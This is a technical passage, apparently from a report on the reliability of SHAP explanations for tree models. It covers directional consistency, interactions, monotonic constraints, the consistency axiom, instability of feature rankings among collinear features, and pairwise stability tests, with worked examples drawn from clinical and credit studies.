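The numerical version of the test computes, for each feature, the Spearman correlation between its values and its SHAP values. Earlier sections used this measure to compare two rankings of features, but here it compares two rankings of the rows, one by feature value and one by SHAP value. A correlation near 1 means the SHAP values rise steadily as the feature value increases, one near −1 means they fall steadily, and one near 0 means they have no overall upward or downward trend.

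A linear term always scores 1 or −1, however small its coefficient, so the measure reflects the direction of an effect but not its size. In the original fever-and-cough tree, fever scores 0.89 even though it always raises the prediction. Feverish patients all have the same feature value, but their SHAP values are either 10 or 30. They therefore all tie when ranked by feature value but do not all tie when ranked by SHAP value, which keeps the correlation below 1.

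Park, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Five‐Year Changes in Nurses’ Compassion Competence and Associated Factors*, applied the measure to data on 332 hospital nurses in South Korea. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM to predict how much each nurse's score on a compassion questionnaire changed between 2018 and 2022. They took each feature's direction from the sign of the correlation and treated correlations between −0.10 and 0.10 as showing no consistent direction. To check the signs, they split the nurses into five groups in 100 ways and left out each group in turn, which gave 500 retrained models per algorithm.

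Change in nurses' participation in hospital affairs ranked first for all three algorithms and had a positive direction. Change in staffing and resources ranked second and had a negative direction. Both features kept their direction in all 500 models of each algorithm, and the next two work-environment features kept theirs in 97% to 100% of models.

A simpler measure of direction, the sign of a feature's average SHAP value, did much worse. For the same four features, it matched the sign from the full sample in only 39% to 71% of models. Positive and negative SHAP values almost cancel in this average, so its sign is mostly due to chance. For a linear term, they cancel exactly if the background consists of the rows being explained.

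The perfect agreement on the top two features is weaker evidence than it might seem with 500 models, because each model trained on four fifths of the same 332 nurses, so any two shared most of their data. The models also failed to predict changes for nurses left out of training. Their average R², the share of variation that a model explains, was between −0.07 and −0.13, so they did slightly worse than predicting the average change for everyone.

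The negative direction for staffing is especially doubtful. In the raw data, the correlation between staffing and the change in compassion was slightly positive (0.06) and not statistically significant. The negative direction appeared only when the models also included the other measures of the work environment, which had correlations of 0.40 to 0.57 with staffing. Park and colleagues suggest that the negative direction may reflect adjustment among correlated features rather than harm from better staffing. A direction can therefore be stable under retraining without being a real effect.

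In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) measured a different kind of sign agreement. They ran XGBoost and neural network models five times each on Australian hospital records and compared the signs of individual patients' SHAP values.

| Outcome predicted | Top feature | Top five features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's readmission within 30 days | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
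| Adult's deterioration within 8 hours | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Random signs would agree about half the time, so the figures for all features are close to chance. Low-ranked features have small SHAP values, which can easily cross zero. These figures don't measure directional consistency, because the sign of one patient's SHAP value also depends on the average. If risk rises steadily with age, a 40-year-old can have a negative SHAP value for age and a 70-year-old a positive one.

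### Exact SHAP values without a gradient

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and predicts its square. If x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the average prediction is 2. Because x is the only feature, its SHAP value is the prediction minus this average.

| x | Prediction | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

Opposite values of x get the same SHAP value, so the correlation is zero. On a beeswarm plot, the bluest and reddest dots would sit together on the right, with the middle colours to their left. Body temperature can affect predicted risk in this way, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous.

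The correlation also depends on which rows the evaluator includes. Without the row where x is −2, the average prediction falls to 1.5 and the SHAP values for −1, 0, 1 and 2 become −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 2.5. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.63. The rule from the nurses study would give this feature a positive direction, although the model still predicts the square of x.

Interactions can remove the gradient in another way. Take two independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and a model that predicts their product. A tree two questions deep can represent this exactly. The average prediction is 0, and it stays at 0 when only one of the features is known. All the change comes when the second feature becomes known, so

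$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1x_2-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

Both features get the same SHAP value in each row. When the first feature is 1, its SHAP value is 0.5 in half the rows and −0.5 in the other half. The same is true when it is −1. The beeswarm plot therefore shows two piles for each feature, each half red and half blue. The plot looks like noise, but the explanation is exact and the two features fully determine the prediction.

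A feature can be important even if its SHAP values don't consistently rise or fall with its value. In the nurses study's LightGBM model, change in work lost through illness accounted for 8.7% of total global importance but had no consistent direction. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether this was due to a curved relationship, an interaction or noise.

### Clean gradients from misleading features

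A clean gradient can also come from a feature that should not be in the model. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia from records that include the number of antibiotic doses each patient received. Doctors gave most of these doses after diagnosing pneumonia, so the model learns to add 20 points of risk per dose. The SHAP value for doses is 20 times the difference between the patient's dose count and the average, so its correlation with dose count is exactly 1. But new arrivals haven't had any doses yet, so the feature can't help distinguish between them. Researchers call this leakage because the training data includes information from after the outcome.

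Confounding can produce an equally clean gradient even when the information is available at prediction time. In the deterioration models of Brankovic and colleagues, the number of recorded vital signs was among the top five features for both XGBoost and the neural network. Staff tend to check patients more often when they are worried about them, so a model could learn that risk rises steadily with the number of readings. This would help it predict deterioration, but taking fewer readings would not make a patient safer.

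A beeswarm plot does not show when or why someone recorded a measurement. The evaluator has to ask the people who collected the data, starting with the features that have the strongest gradients.

### Dependence plots and interaction values

A dependence plot makes it easier to distinguish a curve from an interaction. For the square, it shows a U shape with one SHAP value at each x. For the product, it shows two SHAP values, 0.5 and −0.5, at each value of the first feature. Colouring the dots by the second feature shows that the SHAP values rise with the first feature when the second is 1 and fall when it is −1.

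In the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues, the SHAP value for a systolic blood pressure of 180 varied widely from person to person. Colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised predicted risk more in younger people.

SHAP interaction values put numbers on such patterns. Write Δ<sub>i</sub>(S) for the change in expected output when feature i joins the set S. For features i and j, the calculation begins with how much this change depends on whether j is already known:

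$$\Delta_i(S\cup\{j\}) - \Delta_i(S)$$

It then averages this quantity over the sets S that exclude both features, using weights like those in the Shapley formula, and assigns half the result to each feature. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus the sum of its interaction values.

For a patient with both fever and cough, learning of the fever adds 40 points if the cough is already known and 20 if it is not. The difference of 20 is split equally between the two symptoms, so each gets an interaction value of 10. Subtracting this from fever's SHAP value of 30 leaves a main effect of 20. The same calculation gives fever a main effect of 20 for every feverish patient and −20 for everyone else. The correlation between fever and its main effect is therefore 1, compared with 0.89 for the full SHAP values. In the product example, the main effects are all zero, and in the square example,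 the main effect is the whole SHAP value.

An evaluator can therefore calculate the correlation twice, once using SHAP values and once using main effects. If only the main effects have a clear direction, interactions obscure it in the SHAP values. If neither has a clear direction and the main effects are large, the dependence plot will probably show a curve. The extra calculation is slow for datasets with many features, because interaction values take longer to compute than SHAP values by a factor of the number of features, according to Lundberg and colleagues.

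Interactions in a model may still be noise. Johnsen, Riemer-Sørensen and colleagues (2021), in *A new method for exploring gene–gene and gene–environment interactions in GWAS*, looked for interactions in XGBoost models of obesity trained on UK Biobank data. In one dependence plot, two copies of a gene variant raised predicted risk, but less so in people who also had two copies of a second variant. They then tested the four top-ranked interactions with logistic regression on the data used to rank them. None was significant (p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.85).

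Those tests assumed a specific form of interaction and could have missed others. When Johnsen and colleagues included all 173,468 unrelated people in the study, the p-value for an interaction between sex and a variant of the FTO gene fell to 0.00004. That is still too high to be significant in a search across the whole genome, which involves a huge number of possible pairs.

### When a monotonic constraint guarantees the direction

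Developers who know whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction can enforce this with a monotonic constraint, which prevents the prediction from falling (or from rising) when that feature increases and the others stay fixed. A lender might use one to ensure that missing another payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk of default. XGBoost enforces an increasing constraint within each tree by allowing a split on the constrained feature only if the side with higher feature values gets the higher prediction. It then keeps the predictions of all later leaves on each side from crossing the midpoint between the two sides' predictions.

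Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, sets out a short proof that the constraint carries over to SHAP values calculated against a single background row x′. Suppose feature i rises by c. Terms in the Shapley formula without feature i don't change, so the change in its SHAP value is

$$\sum_S w_S\,\bigl[f(x_i+c,\,x_S,\,x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_i,\,x_S,\,x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \ge 0$$

Here w<sub>S</sub> is the Shapley weight of the set S. The constraint ensures that no bracket is negative, so the sum can't be negative. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property demand monotonicity and note that averaging over many background rows preserves it. Interventional TreeSHAP therefore has the property as long as the background stays the same. The property holds for both log-odds and probabilities, since probability always rises with log-odds.

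Conditional SHAP values lack this guarantee. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that predicts 100x + y on data with three equally common rows, where (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The table shows y's SHAP value in the two rows where x is 1.

| Value function | SHAP value of y when y = 0 | SHAP value of y when y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Conditional | 16.1 | −7.9 |

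The prediction rises by 1 when y goes from 0 to 1, but y's conditional SHAP value falls by 24. In this dataset, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected prediction from 67.3 to 100. Someone looking at the conditional values might conclude that the model violates its constraint.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can fail in a similar way if the model is monotone but was trained without the monotonicity constraint. For example, in a dataset with two binary features, 40% of rows have x = 1 and y = 0, 40% have x = 0 and y = 1, 10% have both equal to 1, and 10% have both equal to 0. A tree that predicts 100x + y but splits on y first gives y a SHAP value of 14.5 when x = 1 and y = 0, and −14.5 when both are 1. XGBoost's constraint would rule out this tree because the average prediction is 80 when y = 0 and 21 when y = 1. Under the constraint, any weighted average of leaves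 on the higher side of a split is at least as large as any weighted average on the lower side, so the path-dependent values can't fall as the feature increases either.

Even with the guarantee, the beeswarm plot may not have a clean gradient, because the guarantee applies to patients who differ only in one feature, and the patients in the plot differ in many. Suppose a model predicts drug exposure as daily dose times number of days, and the background is someone who took nothing. A patient who took 1 mg for ten days has an exposure of 10, and the SHAP value for dose is 5. A patient who took 2 mg for one day has an exposure of 2, and the SHAP value for dose is 1. The second patient has the higher dose but the lower SHAP value, even though raising the dose never lowers the prediction.

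If the constrained feature has no interactions, as in an ensemble of trees that each split only once, its SHAP value depends only on the feature's value, and the gradient is clean. In other models, the evaluator can test the guarantee by raising the feature's value in each row, keeping everything else unchanged, and recalculating the SHAP values with the same background data.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to comparisons between two features. In one of Chen's examples, the predicted risk of default rises by 0.2 for each payment more than two months late and by 0.1 for each payment one to two months late, up to a total increase of 0.3. Against a background of no late payments, an applicant with six very late payments and one less late payment gets SHAP values of 0.25 and 0.05. Per payment, that is 0.042 for the very late ones and 0.05 for the less late one, even though a less late payment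 never adds more to the predicted risk than a very late one would.

### The consistency axiom

The consistency axiom has a similar name but concerns a different comparison. It compares two models' explanations of the same row, whereas directional consistency compares many rows explained for one model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls it monotonicity, which adds to the confusion. In the notation of this report, if f and f′ are the two models and

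$$f'_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f'_x(S) \;\ge\; f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\quad\text{for every } S \text{ without } i,$$

then feature i's SHAP value in f′ must be at least as large as in f. This follows directly from the Shapley formula, which is a weighted average of these differences.

Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the axiom by changing the fever-and-cough tree. The new tree adds 10 to the prediction whenever the patient has a cough, and tests cough first. It predicts 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, so the average prediction is 25. For a patient with both symptoms, knowing only the fever gives 45 and knowing only the cough gives 50. The SHAP value of cough is therefore

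$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(50-25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(90-45) = 12.5 + 22.5 = 35$$

The SHAP value was 30 in the original tree. Both differences rose by 5, from 20 to 25 and from 40 to 45, so the axiom guarantees that the SHAP value can't fall.

Split gain, a common measure of feature importance for trees, moves in the opposite direction. It is the total reduction in prediction error from all the splits on a feature. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calculates it from mean squared error, assuming equal numbers of rows in each leaf and perfect predictions. In the original tree, the error starts at 1,200. The first split, on fever, reduces it to 800, and splitting on cough removes the remaining 800. In the new tree, the error starts at 1,425. The first split, on cough, reduces it to 800, and splitting on fever removes the remaining 800. Cough's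 gain therefore falls from 800 in the original tree to 625 in the new one.

| Measure | Fever, original tree | Cough, original tree | Fever, new tree | Cough, new tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Saabas value, both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value, both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Global importance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 although the new model relies on it more. This happens because the order of the splits changed. If the new tree still tested fever first, cough's gain would rise to 1,025. Saabas's shortcut has the same weakness because it also depends on the order of the splits.

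The axiom, local accuracy and missingness together do not single out SHAP values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a method that adds the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three. If fever always came first, cough's credit would rise from 40 to 45, as the axiom requires, but the original tree's two interchangeable symptoms would get unequal credit. A fourth condition, symmetry, is needed to rule this out. It requires equal credit for features that play the same part.

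The guarantee also applies to the value function f<sub>x</sub>(S), which may not match how the model uses a feature. In the earlier population with correlated symptoms, the model that uses only fever gave cough a conditional SHAP value of 12 for a patient with both symptoms. A new model that adds 20 for a fever and 5 for a cough relies more on cough, but cough's conditional SHAP value falls to 4.75 because fever, which cough helps to predict, now matters less. The axiom still holds for the conditional expectations. Cough's marginal SHAP value rises from 0 to 2.5, in line with the change in the model.

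The consistency axiom doesn't make explanations stable under retraining. If retraining reverses a feature's effect, the SHAP values should reverse too, which the axiom allows. The axiom also doesn't require a clean colour gradient. The square and product examples both satisfy it even though they have a correlation of zero.

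## Deciding whether the feature ranking is clear

Many SHAP analyses end with a bar chart that sorts features by global importance. The chart shows an order even if the first feature leads only by chance. The rank measures used earlier show whether a ranking changed between two runs. To judge whether the ranking is clear, an evaluator also needs to know which features can be reliably ordered, which depends on how large the gap between two bars is compared with its variation across retrained models.

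### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose blood tests A and B both measure inflammation, and each result is either high (1) or low (−1). The two results agree for every patient on record, and half the patients have high results. One model calculates risk, relative to the average, as 8A + 2B points, and another as 2A + 8B. Both models predict 10 points above average for patients with high results and 10 points below for the rest, so any measure of accuracy gives both models the same score on these patients.

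Under the marginal value function, the earlier formula for a linear term gives a global importance of 8 for test A and 2 for test B in the first model, and the reverse in the second. A bar chart of either model would show one test as four times as important as the other.

Error bars calculated across patients would not reveal the problem. In the first model, the absolute SHAP value of test A is 8 for every patient, so its error bar has zero length. The uncertainty appears only when the evaluator compares the two models.

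### How boosting can favour one of two collinear features

Lopsided models like these are possible when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes a way gradient boosting could produce such models.

Tests A and B would reduce the first tree's error almost equally, so a small chance difference in the data determines which one it splits on, say A. The algorithm then subtracts part of this tree's prediction from the outcomes, and the next tree fits the residuals. Both tests are now less useful because the first tree has already captured some of the signal they share. But according to Caraker and colleagues, A keeps a slight advantage because the earlier split on A shaped the residuals. This advantage accumulates over hundreds of trees, and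 A ends up with most of the splits and credit.

The step in the argument about A's advantage is the hardest to justify. The paper supports it with a simplified linear version of boosting in which the outcome is A plus noise and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. A feature's gain is its squared covariance with the residual. At the start, A has a gain of 1 and B has a gain of 0.81. After one boosting step on A with a learning rate of 0.1, the gains are 0.81 and 0.656. The algorithm chooses A again, but the ratio between the gains is still 1.23, so the first boosting step has not increased A's advantage. A has the larger gain because it is the only real cause of the outcome.

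If the outcome depends equally on both features, as in (A + B)/2, linear boosting counteracts concentration on one feature. Each feature starts with a covariance of 0.95. After a step on A, A's covariance falls to 0.855 and B's to 0.8645, so the next step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation. They attribute the concentration in real models to the way trees work: trees split at thresholds, the first split in a deeper tree affects which later splits are useful, and the features each tree may use are chosen at random.

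The evidence for the mechanism therefore comes from experiments. One simulated a group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9 and measured how much of the group's importance went to its top feature. This share rose steadily as a single boosted model gained trees, but stayed flat when the same number of trees was split among independent models whose results were averaged. The rise is more informative than the flat result, because averaging would cancel arbitrary choices whatever their cause.

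Each tree in a random forest trains separately, so no residuals pass from one tree to the next. Suppose a forest has 400 trees and each picks A or B at random for its main split. A gets 200 splits on average, with an SD of 10, so a typical result is 210 against 190. With 10,000 trees, a typical result is about 5,050 against 4,950. The two bars become nearly equal in length, but their order is still arbitrary, since A would lead in about half of such forests.

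### Averaging over independent models

To compare rankings on a larger scale, Caraker and colleagues generated datasets of 5,000 rows and 50 features. The features formed ten groups of five, and every pair of features within a group had the same correlation. The outcome was a weighted sum of the ten group averages plus noise, with weights from 2.0 down to 0. They generated new data 50 times at each level of correlation and measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the 50 rankings.

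They explained XGBoost models in several ways. The usual approach was to train 30 models with different settings and explain the best one. Another was to explain a single model of about 15,000 trees. A third averaged SHAP values over 30 models that differed only in their training seeds. Their own method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, selects about a dozen that use different features, and averages their SHAP values.

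| Source of the ranking | Stability with uncorrelated features | Stability at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| One model of about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 |

Averaging kept the rankings stable as the correlation rose, and plain averaging over seeds did as well as DASH. This suggests that the stability comes from training the models independently rather than from how the analyst selects them. In a second simulation, with nonlinear effects and interactions, DASH did better, scoring 0.887 at a correlation of 0.9, against 0.857 for averaging over seeds and 0.811 for the best single model.

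The very large model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than the paper suggests. It was already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated and shared no signal. It also predicted worse than the best of 30 models at every level of correlation, so some of its instability probably comes from fitting noise.

The stability scores look high partly because Spearman correlation over 50 features changes little when features swap places within a group. If every ranking put the ten groups in the right order but shuffled the five features inside each group at random, the average correlation would still be about 0.990. A score of 0.977 therefore doesn't show that averaging has settled the order of collinear features. The lower scores of single models mean that features from different groups were also changing places, which can happen when one feature receives most of its group's credit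 and the others fall below members of weaker groups.

Caraker and colleagues also report an accuracy score, which compares each ranking with a target that divides credit equally within each group. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH scores 0.988 and the best single model scores 0.978. A model that uses one feature and ignores its four substitutes would score lower even if its SHAP values described it exactly. Caraker and colleagues note this and treat the score as agreement with a chosen target.

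Sharing credit equally can also be the wrong goal. In another simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, but only one affected the outcome. The inactive feature got 6.8% of the credit in the best single model and 8.9% under DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH was 17.3%.

The largest improvement came from a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area. Twenty-one pairs of these measurements have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Over 50 repetitions on the same data, the stability of the ranking was 0.376 for the best single model, 0.862 for averaging over seeds, 0.922 for a random forest and 0.925 for DASH. Single models scored low partly because the search over settings could choose a different depth or learning rate in each repetition. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 lowered stability further,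 to 0.339. Gains this large are unusual. On a dataset of Californian house prices with eight features, stability rose only from 0.969 to 0.978, which was not statistically significant.

Averaging over models also can't remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. In an experiment that crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds, DASH cut the variation due to model choice by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%. An evaluator who wants a ranking that would hold for new patients also needs to resample the training rows.

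### Why no ranking can have all three properties

No single ranking can match both models in the blood test example. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem about three desirable properties of a ranking. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first feature more importance. A stable ranking is the same for every model. A complete ranking has no ties.

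Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it has no ties, it puts one of the tests first, say A. Because it is the same for every model, it also puts A first for the second model. But the second model gives more importance to B, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If the ranking puts B first instead, it is not faithful to the first model, which gives more importance to A. Therefore, no ranking has all three properties.

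The proof needs only one pair of models that rank two features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It does not depend on SHAP, trees or correlation. Collinearity matters because it makes such pairs of models easy to find. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them in a model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. Conditional SHAP values do not avoid the problem when the two features have equal effects.

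The theorem's condition is met even if only one model in a million reverses the ranking, so the theorem does not show how often rankings reverse in practice. The paper's more striking claims, such as that ranking two collinear features is a coin flip, need further assumptions. The coin-flip claim holds if the features are exactly interchangeable and the training algorithm treats them alike, but correlation alone is not enough. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and 48% of models reversed their order. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and only 2% of models reversed them. The paper's simulations give conflicting results on how different the effects have to be for a ranking to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects that differed by 0.2, rankings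 reversed in 48% of cases in one simulation and never in another.

The paper also predicts that boosting gives the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as its substitute, where ρ is their correlation. This formula assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits and that the split counts follow a simple pattern. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios of split counts were 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe such bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The theorem does not depend on the formula's assumptions, and its proof has been verified in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

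### How common unstable pairs are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often the problem occurs. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with different seeds, and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked it in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

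Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because with 20 models, a pair with a true reversal rate of 10% would cross the threshold only about a third of the time. But errors can also inflate the figure. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that varied independently, it would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable. Larger datasets have more pairs that could cross the threshold by chance, which probably explains part of the rise from 35% to 93%.

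The survey also counts a swap between two trivial features near the bottom of the ranking the same as a swap at the top. It is good evidence that retraining often changes the order of some correlated features, but it doesn't show that 68% of published top-five lists are unreliable.

### Testing one pair of features

An evaluator can check a particular pair by retraining the model M times and calculating both features' global importance in each model, on the same rows and with the same background data. Subtracting one from the other gives M gaps. If the average gap is d and the SD of the gaps is s, the test statistic is

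$$Z = \frac{|d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty of the average gap. Caraker and colleagues treat the order as established if Z is at least 1.96 and report a tie otherwise.

Suppose 25 models give an average gap of 0.02 with an SD of 0.08. The standard error of the average is 0.08/5 = 0.016, so Z is 0.02/0.016 = 1.25, and the evaluator should report a tie. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.011 to 0.051. It includes zero but also gaps more than twice as large as the estimate, so the features may still differ in importance, and the tie means only that their order is unknown.

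The SD of the gap has to be calculated from the gap in each model. In the blood test example, each test's importance is 8 in one model and 2 in the other, an SD of 3. If the two importances were independent, the gap's SD would be 4.2. But A's importance rises by as much as B's falls, so the gap is 6 in one model and −6 in the other, and its SD is 6. Separate error bars on the two features would understate the uncertainty about their order.

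For planning, Caraker and colleagues give the number of models needed to order a pair as

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

For this pair, s²/d² is 16, so the formula gives 44 models. The constant 2.71 is 1.645 squared, for a 5% chance that the averaged importances are in the wrong order, which is easier to achieve than passing the test. The table assumes that the true gap is 0.02, the true SD is 0.08 and the gaps follow a normal distribution.

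| Models | Expected Z | Chance that the averaged order is wrong | Chance that the test finds a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 11% | 24% |
| 44 | 1.66 | 5% | 38% |
| 92 | 2.40 | 0.8% | 67% |
| 126 | 2.81 | 0.3% | 80% |

With 44 models, the test would still result in a tie more often than not. Another formula in the same paper shows that a two-in-three chance of separating the pair requires about 92 models. The true gap might also be much smaller than 0.02, and then even 126 models would be too few.

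This distinction is easy to miss in the breast cancer data. The gap between largest perimeter and largest area was about 0.15 SDs, and averages of 25 models still reversed their order 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals at 50 models and conclude that averaging had found the true order. But they trained only 50 models, so they had only one average of 50. With a gap of 0.15 SDs, 50 models give an expected Z of 1.06, which would count as a tie under their own test.

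Passing the test shows that the averaged order is probably right, but individual models may still disagree. If Z is exactly 1.96 with 25 models, the average gap is only 0.39 SDs, and about 35% of single models would show the opposite order. The paper gives a figure of 2.5% for this threshold, which contradicts its own formula for the reversal rate. With 25 models, a 2.5% rate would require a Z of about 9.8. However, the formula tends to overestimate reversals when gaps are very small. Among 674 pairs with gaps below half an SD, it predicted reversals in 40% of models on average, but the actual figure was 18%.

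Several details can make the test unreliable. The paper's sample code trains XGBoost models that differ only in their seeds and leaves the other settings at their defaults. With those defaults the seed has no effect, so the 25 models would be identical and the SD would be zero. The paper also recommends starting with five models. With so few, a threshold of 1.96 would separate about 12% of truly equal pairs, and keeping that rate at 5% requires a threshold of 2.78, from the t-distribution. Testing many pairs also produces more false separations. A dataset with 30 features has 435 pairs, and if all of them were tied, a 5% test would separate about 22.

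Tied features can also fail to form separate groups. Suppose three features have average importances of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, and each gap has an uncertainty of 0.008. Each neighbouring pair has a Z of 1.25 and ties, but the first and third features have a Z of 2.5 and do not. The first feature therefore ranks above the third, while the second could rank anywhere from first to third. Giving each feature a range of possible ranks is clearer than putting them into tied groups.

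Retraining takes time, so Caraker and colleagues also offer a quick screen that needs only one model. It compares how many trees use each feature and flags pairs with similar counts. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. It is therefore unsafe to follow their advice that an analyst can rely on a single model's ranking if the screen flags nothing.

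### The Feature Stability Index

The pairwise test concerns two features at a time. For a single feature, Caraker and colleagues propose the Feature Stability Index (FSI), which compares the variation of its SHAP values across models with its importance. If φ<sub>r,m</sub> is the feature's SHAP value for row r in model m, and φ̄<sub>r</sub> is the average of these values over the models, then

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\text{mean over rows of } \operatorname{SD}_m(\phi_{r,m})}{\text{mean over rows of } |\bar\phi_r|}$$

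Despite the name, a higher FSI means less stability. In the blood test example, a patient with high results has SHAP values for test A of 8 and 2 in the two models, with an average of 5 and an SD of 3. For patients with low results, the average is −5 and the SD is also 3. The FSI is 3/5 = 0.6 for both tests A and B.

The FSI detects instability that some other measures miss. In an earlier example, a feature's SHAP values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 changed sign when the model was retrained. Its global importance was the same in both models, so the pairwise test would detect no variation. But each value averages to zero across the two models, which makes the FSI enormous (the published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero).

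A high FSI is harder to interpret than a low one, because it can mean either that a feature has substitutes or that it hardly matters. The evaluator has to look at the feature's importance and correlations to tell which. In the simulations, features that affected the outcome had an average FSI of 0.29 when uncorrelated and 0.46 at a correlation of 0.95. Features with no effect had an average of 0.91 even when uncorrelated.

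Caraker and colleagues plot each feature's importance against its FSI and divide the plot at the median of each. They label features with high importance and low FSI as robust drivers. But splitting at the median always puts half of the features in the low-FSI group, however stable or unstable they all are. On the breast cancer data, the largest area and the largest perimeter had FSIs of about 0.9 to 1.0 and still counted as robust drivers. In the impossibility paper, the order of these same two features was close to a coin flip.

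### Explaining the model that made the decision

Averaging over models describes what models of this kind tend to learn from the data. Someone refused a loan by one particular model may instead need to know that model's feature ranking. The theorem concerns a choice between models, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a single deployed model has a ranking that anyone can reproduce.

In the blood test example, suppose a hospital uses the model 8A + 2B, and a laboratory error has turned one patient's result on test A from low to high. Correcting the error would lower the predicted risk by 16 points, but the averaged explanation, which gives each test the same weight, implies a drop of only 10. The hospital's own model gives the right answer, and another model's reliance on test B is irrelevant to this patient. Averaged SHAP values also sum to the average prediction of all the models,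 which may differ from the prediction the patient received.

Caraker and colleagues apply averaging to credit refusals. In their simulation of 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for refusal depended in 43% of cases on which of 25 models was used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable top reason, but that reason could be a low salary when the lender's actual model relied mainly on the applicant's bonus.

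For debugging a deployed model, the same paper recommends reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning about instability, alongside the average. This is also better for people affected by a decision. The model's own SHAP values explain the decision, and the comparison across models shows whether the explanation would differ under another equally good model. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease and is less interested in any one model.

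### Grouped features and separable features

When two features are substitutes, the evaluator can often give a clear answer about their combined importance. In the blood test example, adding the SHAP values of A and B for each patient gives 10 or −10 in both models. The combined feature has a global importance of 10 and an FSI of zero, although neither test has a stable importance of its own. Nohara and colleagues summed SHAP values in the same way for the related activity scores in their stroke model.

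Adding SHAP values within each patient before calculating global importance lets opposite effects cancel. If a model computes 8A − 8B and tests A and B agree for every patient on record, their combined importance is 0, which describes their joint effect on these patients. Adding the two global importances instead gives 16, which shows how much the model's output would change if the tests disagreed.

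Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with absolute correlations above 0.5 and reporting a total for each group, with a note that the members are interchangeable. That threshold is low for such a claim. At a correlation of 0.5, one feature accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, so dropping either could lose useful information. Correlations can also form chains, where A correlates with B and B with C, but A and C have little in common. A group's total can vary between models, so the evaluator should run the pairwise test on the totals before ranking the groups. A group of ten features may also rank first partly because of its size.

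A different approach looks for places where the ranking has a clear break. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* treats each feature's importance over repeated runs as a distribution and measures how little two distributions overlap. If p and q are the two density curves, their separation is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

Scores range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold. The paper sets this threshold at 0.9.

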